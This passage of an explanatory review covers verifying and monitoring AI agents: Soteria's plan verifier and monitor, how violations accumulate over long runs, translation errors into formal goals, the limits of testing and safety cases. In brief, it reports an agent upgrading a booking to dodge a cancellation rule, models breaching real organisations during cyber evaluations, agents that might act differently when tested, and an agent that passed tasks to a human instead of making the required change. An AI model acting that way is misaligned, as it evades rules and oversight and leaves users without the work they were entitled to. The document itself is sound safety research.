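- the plan cannot get stuck halfway
- every path through the plan obeys the rules

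Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the model plans to look up the booking, confirm that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it. This plan would fail because the airline also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The verifier reports the broken rule and the model revises the plan, up to eight times. If no version passes completely, the agent uses the best one.

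A monitor then checks each actual call against the rules, since the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the rest of the flowchart shows the agent what it could do instead. Plans also help with rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, because blocking the write does not make the agent read the file.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models, and it broke none of the written rules. The table gives their results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Toolathlon tasks involve long sequences of work with files and documents.

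| Tasks | Completed, no protection | Safe success, no protection | Safe success, AgentSpec | Safe success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64% | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Retail (114) | 54% | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| Toolathlon (43) | 30% | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The retail row shows that blocking can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. AgentSpec barely raised the share of tasks without a violation, from 88% to 89%, but the agent safely completed ten fewer tasks. Soteria nearly doubled the safe success rate, partly because Claude had a plan to follow, which is separate from blocking. Without a plan, Claude often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with 100% when it had a plan.

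The airline and retail results fit the paper's conclusion that agents need not trade safety for usefulness. On Toolathlon, however, Claude completed only 19% of tasks with Soteria, compared with 30% without protection, although more of the completions with Soteria were safe.

It is also unclear how much the verified plans contribute to safety. When the researchers added the components one at a time on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced GPT-5.4-mini's violations from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero. They did not test the monitor without a plan, which would have separated the two effects. In a check with five runs per task and fewer attempts at planning, GPT-5.4-mini safely completed 51% of airline tasks with Soteria and 48% with AgentSpec, and the margins of error overlapped.

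The researchers spent a few hours per benchmark writing a total of 98 rules for the three benchmarks, and corrected some of the rules while auditing the results. An operator in a new domain would not have those results to learn from. Planning is also expensive in conversations, because the agent makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Claude cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without protection.

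Rules that check single steps can allow a sequence of steps whose overall purpose violates policy. In one airline task, an unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The airline's policy does not permit this. But Soteria's cancellation rule accepts any reservation that is in business class when the agent looks it up, so that rule alone would not stop an agent that upgraded the reservation and looked it up again before cancelling.

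### Small risks over many actions

An agent with a 0.1% chance of a violation per action has, as we saw, only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent actions without one (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A monitor that catches most violations can easily leave this much risk. Suppose an agent proposes a violation in 1% of its actions:

| Share of violations the monitor catches | Violations that get through, per action | Chance of none in 1,000 actions |
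|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.06% | 55% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99% |

A monitor that catches 94% of violations therefore fails in almost half of these long runs. The same calculation applies to a language model that judges calls and to a predictor such as ProbGuard, because both miss some violations.

A correct shield leaves the agent in a safe state after every action, so its guarantee is as strong after 1,000 actions as after one. The same is true of the ordering rules that Agent-C and Soteria's monitor enforce exactly, such as identifying a customer before revealing an order. Dantas and colleagues' claim that runtime monitoring gives guarantees only for single steps or short periods seems too pessimistic about such rules. The claim is right about harms that no rule describes, because the monitor lets all of them through and their probabilities accumulate.

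Real violations are also rarely independent. Suppose that an agent breaks no rules in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it misunderstands its task and breaks a rule in one action out of ten, or about 100 times per run. Its average is again 0.1% per action, the same as for the agent with a 37% chance of a clean run. To tell the two apart, an operator has to record violations for each whole run.

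## What verification can establish about a deployed agent

Records of past violations describe an agent's behaviour up to now. To conclude anything about its future behaviour, an operator needs a proof or a statistical argument, and either one depends on four links:

- The formula expresses what people meant by harm.
- The model used in the check matches the world.
- The system that someone checked is the system that is running.
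- Conditions stay as the check assumed.

Suppose a model checker shows that an agent harms someone in at most one task in a million if all four links hold. If there is a 1% chance that a link has failed, and the agent would then harm someone in one task in ten, the overall risk is about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Proving a bound of one in a billion instead would barely change that risk.

### Translating a rule into a formula

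Most people who know what an agent must not do cannot write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate for them. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested language models on a closely related task, translating written descriptions of planning problems into the planning domain definition language (PDDL). A PDDL problem consists of a starting state and a goal, and a planner looks for actions that lead from one to the other. The test problems came from three simple domains, such as stacking blocks.

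The researchers' program turns each translation into a graph of objects and facts, adds every fact that the goal implies, and checks whether the graph matches that of a known correct answer. It compares graphs instead of text because two correct translations can look quite different.

GPT-4o received no task-specific training. A program could parse 96.1% of its translations and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About 74% of the solvable translations would therefore lead to a valid plan for the wrong task.

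An error in translating an instruction into a formal goal can remove a safety condition without any warning. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to put a medicine on the shelf and leave the other bottles where they are. If the translated goal contains only "the medicine is on the shelf", the planner may move the other bottles, because a PDDL goal does not restrict anything it does not mention. A verifier would still confirm that the plan reaches the goal, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

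They trace a figure of 34.2%, for the best fine-tuned model, to the same benchmark. GPT-4o is now an old model, so neither figure is a good guide to how well current models translate. The task also differs from writing a harm constraint. About 80% of the problems in the data set contain more than 40 facts, and the researchers found that long problems were especially difficult, whereas a constraint such as "identify the customer before revealing an order" is short. But the researchers could detect wrong translations only because they already had the right answers. An operator with a new rule has no such answer and can check only whether the translation parses and can be solved, and GPT-4o passed both of those tests.

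The evidence on temporal logic is similar. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write grammatically valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks. Asking the user to clarify ambiguous requirements and breaking long requirements into parts both help, but neither guarantees a correct formula. An operator can also write short scenarios, some of them harmful, and check that the formula rejects only the harmful ones. This would expose the missing condition about the bottles if the operator thought to include a scenario where a bottle moves.

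Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven, including the translation figures, received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two claims rated "moderate" were that models write grammatical temporal formulas and that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases. These ratings may be too high, because the reviewers started every claim at "high", while GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low".

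The review itself has weaknesses. One person did the original screening. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they mostly agreed on which studies qualified, but the search found only 13 of the review's 38 studies. It also found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

### Whether a complete definition of harm is impossible

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that better translation could never be enough, because no specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the correct verdict, harmful or harmless, on each situation, and let *I* be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the verdict before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem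 is

I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof sketch has two premises:

1. Harm is defined outside the specification, so *O* contains information that *I* lacks.
2. A perfect specification would require I(O; I) = H(O), so that *I* fully determined *O*.

The second premise is the definition of "perfect" used here. The first assumes the conclusion, because I(O; I) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about *O* that remains once we know *I*. Claiming that *O* contains information missing from *I* therefore means claiming that some uncertainty remains, which is the theorem.

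Something defined elsewhere can still be copied, just as a photocopy of a timetable can contain everything in the original. Suppose there are four equally likely situations and exactly one is harmful. The uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful, H(O), is then 0.81 bits. A table listing the correct verdict for each situation removes all of that uncertainty, so the theorem is false in this case.

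Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a safety measure, with higher values indicating better alignment, but the four situations show why it would be a poor one.

| Rule | Harmful situation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids only the harmful situation | blocked | 1 |
| Forbids it and one harmless situation | blocked | 0.38 |
| Forbids the three harmless situations | allowed | 1 |

The third rule gets every verdict backwards and still has a perfect ratio, because mutual information measures only whether one can work out the right answer from the rule's answer.

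The paper's other main claims are conjectures, with supporting arguments, about semantic entropy, which measures how widely people differ over what a word means. If half of us count emotional distress as harm and half do not, the word "harm" has one bit of semantic entropy. Young conjectures that when this entropy is above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment, no agent can fully trust its own criteria, and no finite amount of learning can produce a complete definition. The argument for the first conjecture relies on inferring I(O; I) < H(O) from H(O) > 0, and the table of four verdicts is again a counterexample to that inference.

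So the impossibility does not follow. The weaker claim that no single formula can match conflicting views of harm is still plausible, and the disputes over the drone and the refugees support it without any information theory. A designer can respond by stating whose definition the formula uses. A constraint can also prevent harm without being complete. The second rule in the table blocks every harmful option, along with one harmless one. This kind of caution is harder in an open-ended environment, where even a broad prohibition may not cover a harm nobody has imagined.

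### A false assumption about the environment

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The evaluations dated back to April, and Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfiguration. In such evaluations, evaluators ask a model to attack targets set up for the purpose, which is harmless only if the model cannot reach anything else.

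A formal check that also assumed all targets were simulated would have found nothing wrong. If the model of the environment contains only simulated targets, the formula "the agent never breaks into a real organisation" is true of every possible agent, including one that attacks everything it can reach. A proof of the formula would therefore be correct but give no information about the agent.

One remedy is to include in the model the possibility that the assumption "nothing real is within reach" is false. If the model includes a 1% chance that the test environment has a connection to the outside, an agent that attacks everything has up to a 1% chance of breaching a real organisation, and a strict limit on that chance would rule out the agent. Engineers can also test the isolation separately before they start the agent. Both remedies require someone to recognise the assumption first.

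### Whether a program can be checked at all

The third link assumes that someone can check the system. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any such check can do. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

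Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply similar reasoning to harm. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program will harm people.
2. Take any harmless program *T*, and write a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes.
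4. The checker could therefore determine whether any such *T* finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A safety engineer can use a checker that returns "safe" or "don't know", and run only the programs it marks safe. Many compilers already work this way, rejecting some programs that would have run without error because they cannot confirm this in advance. Developers can also write programs to be easy to check, for example by limiting every loop to 1,000 steps. A shield also avoids the problem, because its guarantee holds whatever program proposes the actions.

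A neural network's calculation for a single decision always finishes, so a program could in principle check the network's decision for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, however, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 words, which is too many to check one by one. An agent that writes and runs its own code reintroduces the problem of verifying arbitrary programs, unless the checker examines that code as well. Nobody has shown that an agent as capable as today's language models can be built in a form that is easy to check.

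A certificate applies only to the version of the agent that someone checked. An operator may add a tool or rewrite the agent's instructions, and the supplier may replace the underlying model. Comparing digital fingerprints of the running and checked files would reveal such changes, but a customer who uses a model over the internet has no files to compare.

### What testing can establish

Where proof is impractical, the usual evidence is a series of test runs. Suppose an agent causes harm with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so we can reject such values with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

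p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim about the rate of harm | Runs needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Below 1 in 19.5 million | 58 million |

The last row is the risk per action at which the hypothetical agent in an earlier section had a 5% chance of causing harm in its lifetime. One failure raises the number of runs required by more than half, from 3 million to about 4.7 million for a rate of one in a million.

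Three million one-minute runs would take a single copy of an agent almost six years, but 1,000 copies could finish them in about 50 hours. For software, computing time is often a smaller obstacle than the assumptions behind the formula. If the program that grades the runs misses half the harmful ones, the operator needs 6 million clean runs instead of 3 million. If the 3 million runs are 3,000 scenarios repeated 1,000 times each, they support a strong claim about those scenarios. But if the agent always fails in certain scenarios and never in others, the runs show only that fewer than about one scenario in 1,000 makes it fail.

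The test scenarios must also resemble those the agent will meet in use. An agent that can tell tests from real work may behave differently when tested, in which case no number of tests without harm would establish an upper bound on its rate of harm in use.

### What behaviour reveals about an agent's estimate of harm

Testers cannot record counterfactual harm, since nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without a treatment. An auditor might at least want to know how much harm the agent expects to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much an observer could learn about that expectation from the agent's decisions and their results.

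The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model, and that the model correctly predicts how often each decision leads to a good result. The agent's counterfactual harm gap, Ω, is the probability, according to its own model, that the outcome would be good under the default and bad under the decision it is considering. It follows from this definition that

max{0, P(good, default) − P(good, decision)} ≤ Ω ≤ min{P(good, default), P(bad, decision)}

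The upper limit is the same as the earlier bound on harm itself, so for the two treatments Ω again lies between 0 and 0.2. The theorem as printed gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5 because its formula mistakenly bounds the share of people who would do well under either decision. The paper's proof defines harm correctly just before stating the bound.

One medical agent might believe that its treatment harms nobody, and another that it harms one patient in five, with both beliefs within the correct range. If both agents maximise expected utility, they will treat the same patients with the same results. Behaviour reveals more about these beliefs when a decision makes people worse off on average. If a decision lowers the recovery rate from 80% to 50%, an agent that predicts results correctly must expect to harm at least 30% of patients.

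An observer can infer more from a harm-averse agent's choices if they know λ, the weight the agent gives to harm. Suppose an agent with λ = 2 refuses to give a treatment that would raise recovery from 50% to 80%. Under the rule from Watson and Beckers, the agent must believe that the treatment harms at least 15% of patients (0.3/2).

The same paper has an even more negative result about fairness. It calls a decision counterfactually fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, such as another race or gender. The values of the agent's estimate of the difference between these outcomes that are consistent with its behaviour always span a full unit and include zero. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour alone that the agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

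### When conditions change

Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what an agent will do in new conditions. In the paper's main example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in its present patients. Treatment A helps 60% of them and treatment B helps 40%, so the agent prefers A. It then moves to patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the agent has seen so far, but they make opposite predictions for the new patients:

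| Agent's causal model | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 80% |

An agent with the first model will keep prescribing A, and one with the second will switch to B. An observer who has recorded every previous decision cannot tell which model the agent has. If the observer knows that something about the patients has changed but not what, the paper proves that the observer cannot rule out any decision. Watching the agent in several settings can help, since fewer models will fit all the results.

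An operator should therefore write down the conditions under which the check was valid and monitor them while the agent runs. For the medical agent, one condition would be that patients are not taking drugs that affect blood pressure. If that changes, the agent should hand its decisions to a doctor until someone repeats the check.

### Designs built around a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems around three explicit components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a strict proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

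A certificate would cover every situation in the world model, including rare ones that tests would miss. An explicit world model would also let an auditor read off the expected harm, which the auditor could not determine from behaviour alone.

Critics can object that the proposal moves the difficulty into the world model. A model of an insulin pump needs some physiology and mechanics, but a model of a general assistant would have to predict how its advice affects the people who read it. The model can allow for more outcomes than could really occur, but if it allows for too many, the verifier will reject every useful action. Existing results are also far from this goal. According to Dantas and colleagues, verified systems for language-model agents handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can involve hundreds. The approach looks most realistic for narrow systems whose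 effects engineers already know how to model.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract under which its guarantee holds if its assumption holds, here with some stated probability. One component's guarantee then serves as the next component's assumption. The paper's example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if someone needs it, and not disturb anyone's rest.

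| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | an authorised person made the request | the plan follows the instructions, policies and ethical rules | rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | the plan is acceptable | the robot acts only in conditions it is certified for | blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | conditions are as certified | no collisions or excessive force | stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

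If the guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the chance that all three hold is at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

whether or not the failures are independent. With 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, this gives 0.94. An exact figure comes from multiplying the probability of the first guarantee by that of the second given the first, and then by that of the third given both.

The paper's tighter bound adds to the simple bound the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, it is wrong because it doesn't subtract the probability that all three fail at once. Suppose the layers rely on the same language model, which fails 10% of the time and causes all three to fail. Each guarantee then holds with probability 0.9, and so do all three together. The simple bound gives 0.7. The tighter one adds 0.1 for each of the three pairs and gives 1.0, which would certify an unsafe robot as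 perfectly safe. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs always gives a valid bound, and here it gives the correct 0.9.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs at least three layers because the relevant information arrives at three different times. A request can be checked before the robot looks around, the state of the ward only after the robot's sensors have measured it, and the robot's movements only while it moves. A design with fewer stages must therefore check something at the wrong time or, they add, contain the three stages inside a single component. The second possibility weakens the claim considerably, because a single program that runs its checks at three moments would count as three layers. The argument thus establishes when to check but not how many components to build. It also fits a robot better than an email assistant, which has no physical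 movements to control.

Nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods for independent samples do not apply, and each new version of the model requires new estimates. The contracts also do not require the robot to be useful, so a layer that blocked every action could still satisfy its contract.

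An ordinary assume-guarantee contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. One proposal is to design contracts in which a small departure from the assumption weakens the guarantee by a proportionate amount. Engineers could measure how much darker a corridor is than the certified limit. They have no comparable measure for an instruction that differs slightly from those in the tests, because changing a single word can reverse its meaning.

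### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long required them. Unlike a proof, a safety case can combine mathematics, test results and expert judgement, which suits an agent whose four links need different kinds of evidence. The argument for Bengio and colleagues' Predictor took this form. For the delivery robot that must not bump into people, part of a safety case might look like this:

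| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "Bump" covers the contacts that matter | nurses judged 200 recorded encounters, and the formula agreed | a patient falls while avoiding the robot |
| Driving on bumps a person at most 10% of the time | 1,000 trials with padded dummies | people step sideways and dummies do not |
| The checked software is running | matching fingerprints at each start | an update after the robot has started |
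| The ward stays as it was in the trials | a monitor stops the robot in unmapped areas | a new floor surface lengthens its stopping distance |

The last column matters because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer whose agent has passed millions of tests could easily make the same assumption. One safeguard is to give reviewers who do not answer to the developer access to the running system and have them try to cause the events in the last column.
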